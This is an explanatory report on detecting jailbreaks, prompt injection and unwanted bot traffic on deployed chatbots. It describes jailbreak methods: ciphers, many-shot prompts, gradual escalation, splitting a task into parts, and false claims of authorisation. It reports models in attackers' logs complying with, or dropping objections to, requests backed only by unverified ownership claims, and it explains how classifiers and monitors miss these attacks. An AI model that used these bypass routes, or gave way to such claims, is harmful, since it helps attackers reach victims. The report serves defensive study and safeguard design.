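# Detecting jailbreak attempts and unwanted bots on deployed chatbots, and the limits of detection

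## What jailbreaks and unwanted bots are, and where a platform can look for them

A public chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini is a large language model that a company runs on its own servers and offers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The company trains the model to turn down some requests and sets terms on who may use the service and how. Some users try to jailbreak the model, which means wording requests so that it drops its safety behaviour. Others run software against the service in ways the terms forbid, such as networks of fake accounts or scripts that pose as people. Providers try to detect both among the far larger number of people who use the service for ordinary things.

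### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The defence closest to the model is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to produce what this training, or any other safeguard, should prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines it as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's output, where "direct" means that the attacker is the main user of the system. Not every attempt to trick a chatbot counts as a jailbreak. In a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic explains that it does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The company publishes those prompts anyway.

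Many jailbreak attempts can succeed against a model protected only by refusal training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% did in one test. That rate applies only to the test's attacks, not to whatever users try, but such failures are why providers add safety classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller models that judge whether a request or an answer is prohibited.

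Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) roughly ranks jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something the provider had blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most of the prohibited requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, partly because some harms take several steps to cause. Anthropic points out that a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps, while someone with a narrow one may have to find another jailbreak for the next step. NIST distinguishes universality from transferability, which means that an attack developed on one model also works on a different one.

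Prompt injection is a separate problem from jailbreaking, though the two are often confused. The hostile text reaches the model through a document, email or web page that the model reads while doing a job for somebody. In one example from NIST, a model built into an email program receives a message with planted instructions and forwards private mail to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong, so a provider that banned the account would be punishing the victim. Sources use the term differently. NIST calls this kind of injection "indirect" and uses "direct" for the kind that comes from the user, while Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page mentions prompt injections as an example of users trying to get around safety protections. Jailbreaks and indirect injections differ in who put the text there, but their wording can be much the same, so a detector that looks only at the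 text may flag both.

### Unwanted automation

Automated use is not in itself a violation on these platforms. Providers sell API access so that other companies' programs can send requests, and many people now have AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their behalf, which call a chatbot all day. Whether a script is unwelcome depends on the provider's terms, which differ more than one might expect.

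Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to access the service "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except when they use an API key (a credential that identifies a paying developer) or Anthropic explicitly permits it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) have a narrower ban, under which users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or circumvent rate limits, the caps on how much one user can send. Google's general terms (2026), which took effect on July 30, forbid automated access only when it is "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages", though individual Google services can add their own rules. A script that types one question a day into a chat window would break Anthropic's consumer terms unless the company had allowed it, but it might well be acceptable under Google's general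 terms.

A platform can also allow a program through one route and forbid it through another. OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit extracting data from its services except as permitted through the APIs. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* covers a dispute over people who had connected OpenClaw, an outside agent program, to Claude using their consumer subscription login. Anthropic's documentation prohibited this and required such tools to use an API key. Some users reported disabled accounts, and the company responded that it was only clarifying existing language and would not be cancelling accounts. The agent could be permitted or forbidden without any change in its behaviour, which is a problem for any detector that tries to recognise bots by how they behave.

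Even traffic that arrives through an API can be unwanted because of its purpose. Anthropic bars its consumer users from reselling the service or using it to develop competing models, and OpenAI forbids using its output to develop competing models. A distillation campaign, the mass collection of one model's answers to train another against the provider's terms, is therefore misuse whether or not it comes through an API.

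All three companies also forbid users to bypass protective measures. Google specifically names "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" as abuse, except in its own safety and bug testing programs. In its redeployment post, Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model for review. So some jailbreak attempts on a platform come from people trying to help it.

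### Why the two problems meet

Jailbreakers and bot operators can be different people. Someone can look for a jailbreak by hand from a single account, while a bot operator can run thousands of accounts that send only harmless programming questions. The two overlap in their need for accounts.

Breaking a well-defended model tends to take many tries. Anthropic had red-teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) make 198,000 attempts on its newer classifiers over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An outsider who needed anything like that many attempts would leave a long record, and would have to keep finding new accounts if the provider banned them for repeated violations. This is presumably why NIST's mitigations for direct prompting attacks include bans, identity checks and query limits as well as measures that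 deal with the text itself.

The argument is incomplete, though, because some attacks transfer between models. An attacker can do much of the searching on a model with public weights, where no provider is watching, and then bring an attack that already works to the platform. Account controls do little against someone who needs only a few tries.

Bot networks can also carry jailbreak traffic. A proxy reseller sells access to a chatbot through accounts it controls, which hides the real users from the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic does not report finding jailbreaks in that traffic, but a reseller's customers can send them. If the provider bans an account for a jailbreak, the customer who sent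 it can continue through another account.

### Following one message

A chatbot provider can first check users at sign-up, before they type a question. Anthropic and OpenAI both require accurate registration details and sometimes ask for more. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie when a user tries to reach certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, and organisations also supply their address and registration number. OpenAI also occasionally asks for government ID, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. These checks can come long after the account was opened, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes checks on accounts that have already drawn attention. The chat platform Discord chose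 the same verification company as Anthropic in February 2026 but backed out after its users objected to handing over their IDs.

Providers often learn little about their users at sign-up. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

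A platform can also look at the network connection. Anthropic's privacy policy lists what a device sends automatically, including the device type, browser, internet provider, time zone and IP address, from which the company can estimate a location. A provider can use this information to block connections from countries it does not serve, or to slow down a client that sends too much. But if the user connects through a proxy, the provider sees the proxy's IP address instead of the user's.

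Once the request arrives, a safety classifier can judge it before the model answers. NIST also lists filters that look for keywords or improbable strings of text, and systems that paraphrase a request before passing it on, which can be expensive and can reduce the quality of the answer. Blocking a request at this stage prevents the model from producing a harmful answer, but many requests look innocent until one sees the model's response.

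As the model processes the request, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, that it uses to write the answer. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange appears to be. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. Anthropic found that probes and outside classifiers detect partly different things, so it uses them together. A probe that scores harmfulness does not show whether a person or a script sent the request.

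A provider's last chance to intervene is to check the model's answer before it reaches the user. A classifier that sees only the answer can miss dangerous content, because a user can get the model to write about it in disguised terms. Anthropic therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it. A provider can also respond to a blocked request without refusing it. With Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

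After the chatbot answers, the exchange becomes part of the account's history. Forty variations on an odd request in one afternoon are much more suspicious than a single one. Google combines automated systems with human review, notifies users whose violations it has confirmed, and may restrict their accounts if the violations continue. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic can train models on conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training.

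Finally, the provider can compare accounts with one another. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns using links between accounts, including shared payment methods, related IP addresses and closely coordinated timing. For this kind of misuse, comparing accounts matters more than classifying single messages, because each request may be harmless and only the repetition across hundreds of accounts reveals the campaign.

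### Missed cases and false positives

A detector at any of these points can miss something prohibited, or it can flag a legitimate request or user by mistake, which is called a false positive. Detectors typically produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request or user is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more legitimate ones, and raising it has the opposite effect.

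No threshold can block every harmful request and allow every harmless one when their scores overlap, and in some fields they overlap because people with opposite intentions ask for the same thing. In security work, to take Anthropic's example, a tester hired to break into a company's network needs much the same help as a criminal. They differ in who they are and what authorization they have, which the text of a request rarely proves. A platform could tell such requests apart with better information about its users, but not by adjusting the threshold. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk work of this kind on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

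A provider has to decide whether it is worse to block harmless requests or to miss harmful ones. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It later trained a new classifier against a reported jailbreak. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a newer boundary that catches many fewer benign requests than the one used at launch.

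Systems that judge accounts make the same two errors, but a mistaken ban can shut a user out of the whole service, whereas a false positive on a request blocks only one answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer appeals.

Adding a detector reduces missed cases only if it catches some that the others miss. NIST cautions that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

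## The main kinds of jailbreak attempt and the traces they leave

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups 34 published jailbreak methods into seven types by mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also uses seven categories, but different ones, based on earlier research and 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model. Sorting jailbreaks by the traces they leave is more useful to a provider trying to detect them. Some make a single request look strange, while others look ordinary until one reads the whole conversation. Plain lies about who the user is may be the hardest to spot, because honest users make the same claims.

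### Traces in a single request

One kind of jailbreak attempt disguises the request, for example with a cipher or a coded vocabulary, so that a filter misses it but the model can still interpret it. Ciphers leave an easily measured trace. A chatbot processes text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that its tokenizer learned from ordinary writing. A common word is often a single token, but enciphered text breaks into many short ones. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) flagged prompts by their average number of characters per token. They report near-perfect accuracy in tests on more than 100,000 prompts, even for very short inputs.

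The check takes very little computation and can run on a request before the model answers. On a public chatbot it would presumably also flag programmers who paste in encoded data for legitimate reasons, so it seems better suited to selecting requests for closer inspection than to blocking them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes filters that decode encoded text before the model receives it.

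Counting characters does not help detect disguises made of ordinary words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to replace sensitive terms in its answer with innocent ones. Exchange classifiers are meant to catch this kind of disguise.

Another kind of strange text is the machine-generated string, a sequence of characters that a program searches for because adding it to a request makes the model or its classifier misjudge the request. Such strings often have high perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A jumble of unrelated fragments scores higher than ordinary prose, so a provider can look for this trace in the request too. The survey *Jailbreaking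 LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports earlier research in which simple defences of this kind worked well, because finding strings that also got around the defence took attackers too much computing.

That protection only works against strings that look unnatural. Attackers can also use one language model to write and revise prompts for use against another, and these prompts are fluent. Xu and colleagues rate most attacks of this type as highly diverse, with more than 100 variants for a single goal, so comparing new prompts with a list of known ones will miss many of them. The account's history is a better place to look, though the record of an attack can be short. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), an early attack of this kind needed only about twenty queries.

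Another kind of jailbreak uses a very long prompt, filled with so much of one kind of material that it outweighs the model's safety training. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that this worked on the company's own models and other developers' models, often with less text on larger models. The trace is a long, repetitive structure inside one request, which a detector can find before the model answers if it scans the whole input.

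Anthropic trained the model to refuse such prompts, but this only delayed the problem, because a longer prompt still worked. Classifying and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic could have prevented the attack entirely by reducing the maximum input length, but it did not want to take long inputs away from other users. Length alone is an even weaker sign of abuse now that people routinely give models entire codebases.

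### Traces across a conversation

In gradual escalation, a user starts with harmless questions and moves towards a prohibited one in small steps. In April 2024 Microsoft described one such technique, called Crescendo, which usually got past the leading models of the time in fewer than ten turns. Microsoft's filters could not detect it because they checked each message separately, and no single message was a threat. Each message also asked for only slightly more than the model had already written, so there was little in it to trigger a refusal.

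Microsoft told other vendors about the technique, updated its own products and changed its input filters to check the whole conversation. Giving the existing detectors more of the conversation, without otherwise improving them, made the technique significantly less effective, because they could already detect the pattern but had been given too little text. Microsoft also added a separate detection model, which the attacker's instructions to the chatbot are less likely to influence.

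Newer detectors are designed for whole conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler. It condenses each turn, then examines how the turns relate, going back to the detailed text where necessary. On 14,038 conversations it reached an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of jailbreaks caught. It beat Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, by 0.07 and had half the false-positive rate. The result is good, but F1 depends on how common jailbreaks are in the test set, and they are much rarer on a public chatbot.

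An attacker can also split a prohibited task into parts that each look harmless, then combine the results. Unlike an escalating conversation, a split one may never contain an openly harmful request. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations with AI agents. Their 582 harmful tasks had three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning they gave a harmful conversation a higher suspicion score than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

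The monitors were much worse at flagging the conversation at the right moment, and all of them did poorly. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attacker's goal. A late flag can still help a provider decide whether to ban an account, but it cannot bring back stolen data. An early flag interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong.

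Even a perfect conversation monitor would miss parts of a request that the attacker sends in separate conversations. The provider would have to look for them in the account's history, or compare accounts if the attacker uses several. An attacker can also split a request within one prompt by scattering fragments through unrelated text and having the model reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues found that this often becomes detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled fragments tend to resemble ciphers that their classifiers could already block.

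### False claims of permission or role

In the last and simplest kind of attempt, the user claims a role or authorisation that would make the request acceptable, or tells the model that its usual rules do not apply.

Skeleton Key is a well-known example. In Microsoft's tests between April and May 2024, it worked on seven models from six other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the company notified the other vendors, updated the models behind its Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, a filter on its Azure cloud platform, to detect and block the technique. Skeleton Key, like Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, is now a historical example. The 2024 tests show that these families of jailbreak exist, but not that the same prompts work on current models.

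Detectors can recognise false claims when attackers reuse the same wording. Xu and colleagues observe that human-designed jailbreaks often reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A provider can compare an incoming prompt with clusters of known jailbreaks, using numerical representations of meaning so that small changes in wording do not matter. This works less well when somebody claims in a single sentence to own a server, because the sentence has no odd characters or unusual length and is often true.

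The provider can therefore test such a claim most directly by vetting the user at sign-up or before granting access to sensitive capabilities. Without this vetting, a detector can still look for contradictions between the user's claims and later requests.

### What attackers' own logs contain

Most of this evidence comes from researchers and red-teamers. Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published rare evidence of actual misuse in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). It collected prompt histories and related files from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

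Talos found that users usually claimed to have permission, often by saying they owned the equipment, and the model complied without asking for proof. Other users described their work as part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, citing work by Google's threat intelligence group, also describes attackers who posed as students in a hacking contest.

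Some attackers used more elaborate methods. One wrote the claim of authorisation into the tool's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session. The attacker then didn't have to argue the point again, but the provider may be able to look for this, since much the same text would appear at the start of each session. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, gave none of them the full objective, and worded the instructions neutrally. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

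In several cases, later parts of the same logs contradicted the user's story. One user asked for a tool to test the defences of a home network, then complained about problems connecting nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another wanted to send bulk email, and the model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service. It withdrew the objection when the user claimed that they were former customers, although the dataset names pointed to other companies. In both cases, a detector that compared the claim with the rest of the session would have had evidence against it that was missing from the message containing the claim.

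The models refused some requests. In the Android TV case, the model objected repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic tool. Another operator's model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations a short claim of ownership was enough to start an attack. When a model refused a Spanish-speaking attacker, he or she switched to an uncensored one. The refusal stopped the misuse on that provider's service but did little to protect the eventual victims.

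These logs are not a representative sample. Talos does not give the total number of logs or attackers, or the share of requests that succeeded, so we can't put a percentage on "most". The sample includes only people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may behave differently. It also comes mainly from coding tools and security work, so we can learn little from it about people who use an ordinary chat window to ask about biological weapons. Some of the users may have been legitimate testers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that the models also have to support people who do such work for a living.

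Axios reports that some attackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts and API credentials. The history of such an account would mix the attacker's requests with the real owner's, and banning the account would punish the owner too.

The logs look very different from the jailbreaks that experts submit. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. People probably go to the trouble of disguising a request when a classifier would otherwise block it, whereas the attackers Talos studied mostly got what they wanted by asking in plain language. If providers made that harder, real misuse might look more like the experts' jailbreaks.

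### How a jailbreak can damage the answer

Disguise has a price for the attacker, because a model that has to decode a question and encode its answer may get the answer wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found early evidence of this. The jailbreaks that made a model more willing to respond also tended to make it less able to respond well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named the loss and defined it as the fraction of the model's baseline usefulness that disappears after the jailbreak:

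jailbreak tax = (baseline score − score under the jailbreak) / baseline score

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss for two jailbreaks that split up requests and disguised the answers. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with harmless multiple-choice questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under the first jailbreak, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and to 49% under the second. As a share of the normal score, the jailbreak tax was therefore about 56% for the first and 34% for the second.

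The loss averaged about 45%, but an attacker who knew of both jailbreaks would choose the one that did less damage to the model's ability. The two attacks are of the same general kind yet caused very different losses, so getting past a safeguard does not reduce ability by a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably develop other jailbreaks that preserve still more of the model's ability. Two jailbreaks are too few to estimate how low the loss can go, but they are enough to show that a provider should not count on a large one.

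Later results support that concern. Zhu and colleagues ran their 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, trying ten ways of prompting for each and keeping the best score, as a determined attacker would. Scores fell by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. The strongest attack they tried, which uses machine-generated strings, lowered Opus 4.6's score by just 2%.

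The loss was larger on tasks that require reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, a few of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a longer agentic task by 40%. Some jailbreaks may therefore still make a model much less useful to an attacker who wants it to complete a complicated project.

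Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Anthropic's current classifiers also block most of their 28 jailbreaks, so the figures describe how much ability a model would keep if a jailbreak did get through. They recommend that safety cases, a developer's structured arguments that a model is safe to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable.

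They also found that jailbreaks which add more text to a request tend to reduce the model's capability more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This is bad for detection, because the jailbreaks that leave the model most capable would then tend to give a detector the least extra text to examine.

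## Classifiers that read the conversation

A safety classifier has to recognise prohibited content in any form, whereas a check for ciphers or repetitive text looks only for those patterns. Developers therefore train the classifier on large numbers of examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version of its system, but omits some details for security.

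### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which kinds of content are prohibited and which are allowed. The chemical-weapons version, for example, prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. The rules about allowed content keep the classifier from treating the whole subject as dangerous. To cover a new kind of harm, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new training data from them.

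A language model then turns the rules into examples. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write the harmful ones, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. This model writes requests across the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.

These examples are too plain to prepare a classifier for jailbreaks, so Anthropic makes altered copies by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Each copy keeps its original label because its meaning hasn't changed. Anthropic also gives a model descriptions of known techniques and has it write new attacks, including long prompts and attacks that take several turns. Finally, it adds harmless text collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

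The classifiers are language models too, and Anthropic fine-tunes them on this data, continuing their training on the narrower task. Classifying a request is fairly simple because the whole text is available at once. Answers are harder to classify because chatbots stream them, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, so a classifier that waited for the end would be too late. Anthropic's answer classifier therefore estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

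During training, the estimate after token t is

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the classifier's raw score at that token, between 0 and 1, and ω is a weight. Training adjusts the classifier to bring pₜ closer to the label of the whole answer, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The maximum reflects what happens on the live service, where a single high score ends the answer and no later score can undo that. But if Anthropic used only the maximum, each example would correct the classifier at just one token, which can make training unstable. It therefore starts with ω = 0 and raises it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

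In the last step, calibration, the developers choose the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues did this by fixing the flag rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For a flag rate of 0.1% on 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score. Presumably very few of these conversations are about weapons of mass destruction, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. The 2025 system had two classifiers and so needed two thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. One of those limits applied to OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous.

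Results on a public dataset only roughly predict how a classifier will behave on a live service. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two systems to refuse 0.1% of queries on WildChat, but on Anthropic's traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

Early versions of a classifier can be far too strict to use. Anthropic designed one prototype to be as hard to jailbreak as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic then wrote many more rules about allowed content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Fewer of the red-teamers' earlier attacks succeeded against the new version, but the red-teamers had not designed them to beat it.

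### Request, answer or exchange

A request classifier runs before the model responds, so it can block a request that the model would have answered harmlessly. It can also miss harmful requests that look innocent on their own.

An answer classifier judges the text the user would receive. It can catch a jailbreak without recognising the technique, because a successful jailbreak normally has to produce harmful text. This helps against very long prompts and machine-generated strings, because the answer can still be in plain language. It is weak against answers that make sense only to someone who has read the request.

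Anthropic's 2025 system used both a request classifier and an answer classifier, and the company tried to make each catch what the other missed. It trained the request classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, because the answer classifier could not read an answer in that code. Sharma and colleagues measured each part's contribution on a sample of prompts from their red-teamers. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and also adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

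Stopping an answer partway through also depends on the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's red-teaming programme, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak was due to a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Even when the software works, the user has already seen whatever came before the flag.

Anthropic's main automated test used a version of the system that blocked chemical-weapons content and guarded a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The attacks targeted ten prohibited questions. Sharma and colleagues built them from published techniques, techniques their own red-teamers had discovered, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any prompt that did not get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. From the rest, they held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers'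 training data.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of the attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computation than the chatbot alone. The increase in refusals is a rough estimate, because it amounts to only 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

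Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also tested whether they could avoid the training by prompting a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as the classifier. They prompted it in three different ways. The trained classifiers, made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. Larger classifiers, more training data and a wider range of altered examples generally improved the results further.

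Later testing exposed a flaw in using two separate classifiers. Attackers could combine a fragmented request with a disguised answer, so neither classifier detected anything harmful in its half of the exchange.

Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, then checks the answer together with the request, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. The system reuses computation from text it has already processed, so the classifier doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every batch. Anthropic didn't need a special training method, because its existing request classifier worked well when it was also given the answer.

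The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, mainly because the old answer classifier had been a smaller model. That increase is relative to the safeguards' computation, not the whole chatbot's. If the safeguards had added 23.7% to the chatbot's computation, as in the 2025 test, a 50% increase would bring that to about 36%. Anthropic later cut the added computation sharply by screening the traffic first with detectors that needed less of it.

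It is unclear how much the extra computation improved protection. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often per query against the new system, but Cunningham and colleagues counted only two in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one. The old rate would have produced about four in 226,000 queries, so chance could explain much of the difference. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The better argument for the change is that it removed a known blind spot without causing more false alarms. The refusal rates mentioned above were 0.073% for the old pair and 0.038% for the exchange classifier.

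An exchange classifier still sees only one conversation, so it can't connect a task split across accounts or verify a user's claims.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement, a two-tier monitor that scans messages in every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity, the areas where OpenAI considers the model's abilities most open to severe misuse. If it does, the content goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner works out which category in a written list of threats the response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk.

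A student's question about viruses would therefore trigger the first tier and pass the second. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, so a small, fast model can do it for all traffic. But the first tier must send on a great deal of harmless material, especially on a service with many programmers. It could also miss a conversation if the user disguises the topic, and the safety reasoner would then never examine it. Anthropic's first stage, by contrast, looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

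OpenAI bases some of its topic classifiers on the model's internal activations, which may make disguising a request less effective. In some higher-risk settings, it also uses activation classifiers to detect when the model may be about to produce something harmful. The system then pauses the answer while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues, so a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

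The second tier can apply different rules to different people. By default it blocks some work that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. Security researchers and life-science organisations that OpenAI has vetted can get a more permissive configuration, although monitoring continues and the highest-risk help remains blocked. This partly addresses the problem that the text of a request rarely proves who sent it.

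OpenAI trains the model to refuse biological requests separately from training its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same cases. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the protections together by giving the guarded GPT-6 Astra one set of requests that it thought the model should refuse and another that it thought harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also turned away 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The test counted the model's own refusals as well as full blocks, so it does not show how much of either change came from the classifiers.

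Google also treats classifiers and similar measures as one layer among several. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately covers the model's training, the safeguards that run while the model is answering, and the monitoring of accounts after launch.

### Guard models that any operator can run

A company that runs its own chatbot on an open-weight model can use a guard model, which is a safety classifier published for others to run. It does not get the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own chatbots. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early guard model based on a language model, and it could classify both requests and answers. Researchers have since tried to improve on it by having the guard model reason before it classifies.

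*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard model that writes the best case that a request is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and compares the two before giving a verdict. This is meant for ambiguous requests, where a guard that settles on one reading too early may refuse a legitimate user or miss something dangerous. For each request it classifies as unsafe, ARBITER also lists the words that led to the verdict, which could help a person reviewing the decision.

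With eight billion parameters, ARBITER is small enough for many companies to run. Islam and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different collection of labelled prompts, and tested each version on all three collections. They reported F1 scores for the unsafe class, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the three versions with OpenAI's moderation service, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning model whose training data drew on all three collections.

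| Guard | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 37.8 | 12.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.3 | 76.8 | not reported |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| ARBITER trained on AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ARBITER trained on ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Each of the three versions of ARBITER outscored the other two on the collection it was trained on. On ToxicChat, the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 14 points lower than the version trained on ToxicChat, even though both used the same base model and method. The collections may define "unsafe" differently, which probably explains part of the gap. An operator has the same problem when its rules differ from those used to label a guard's training data.

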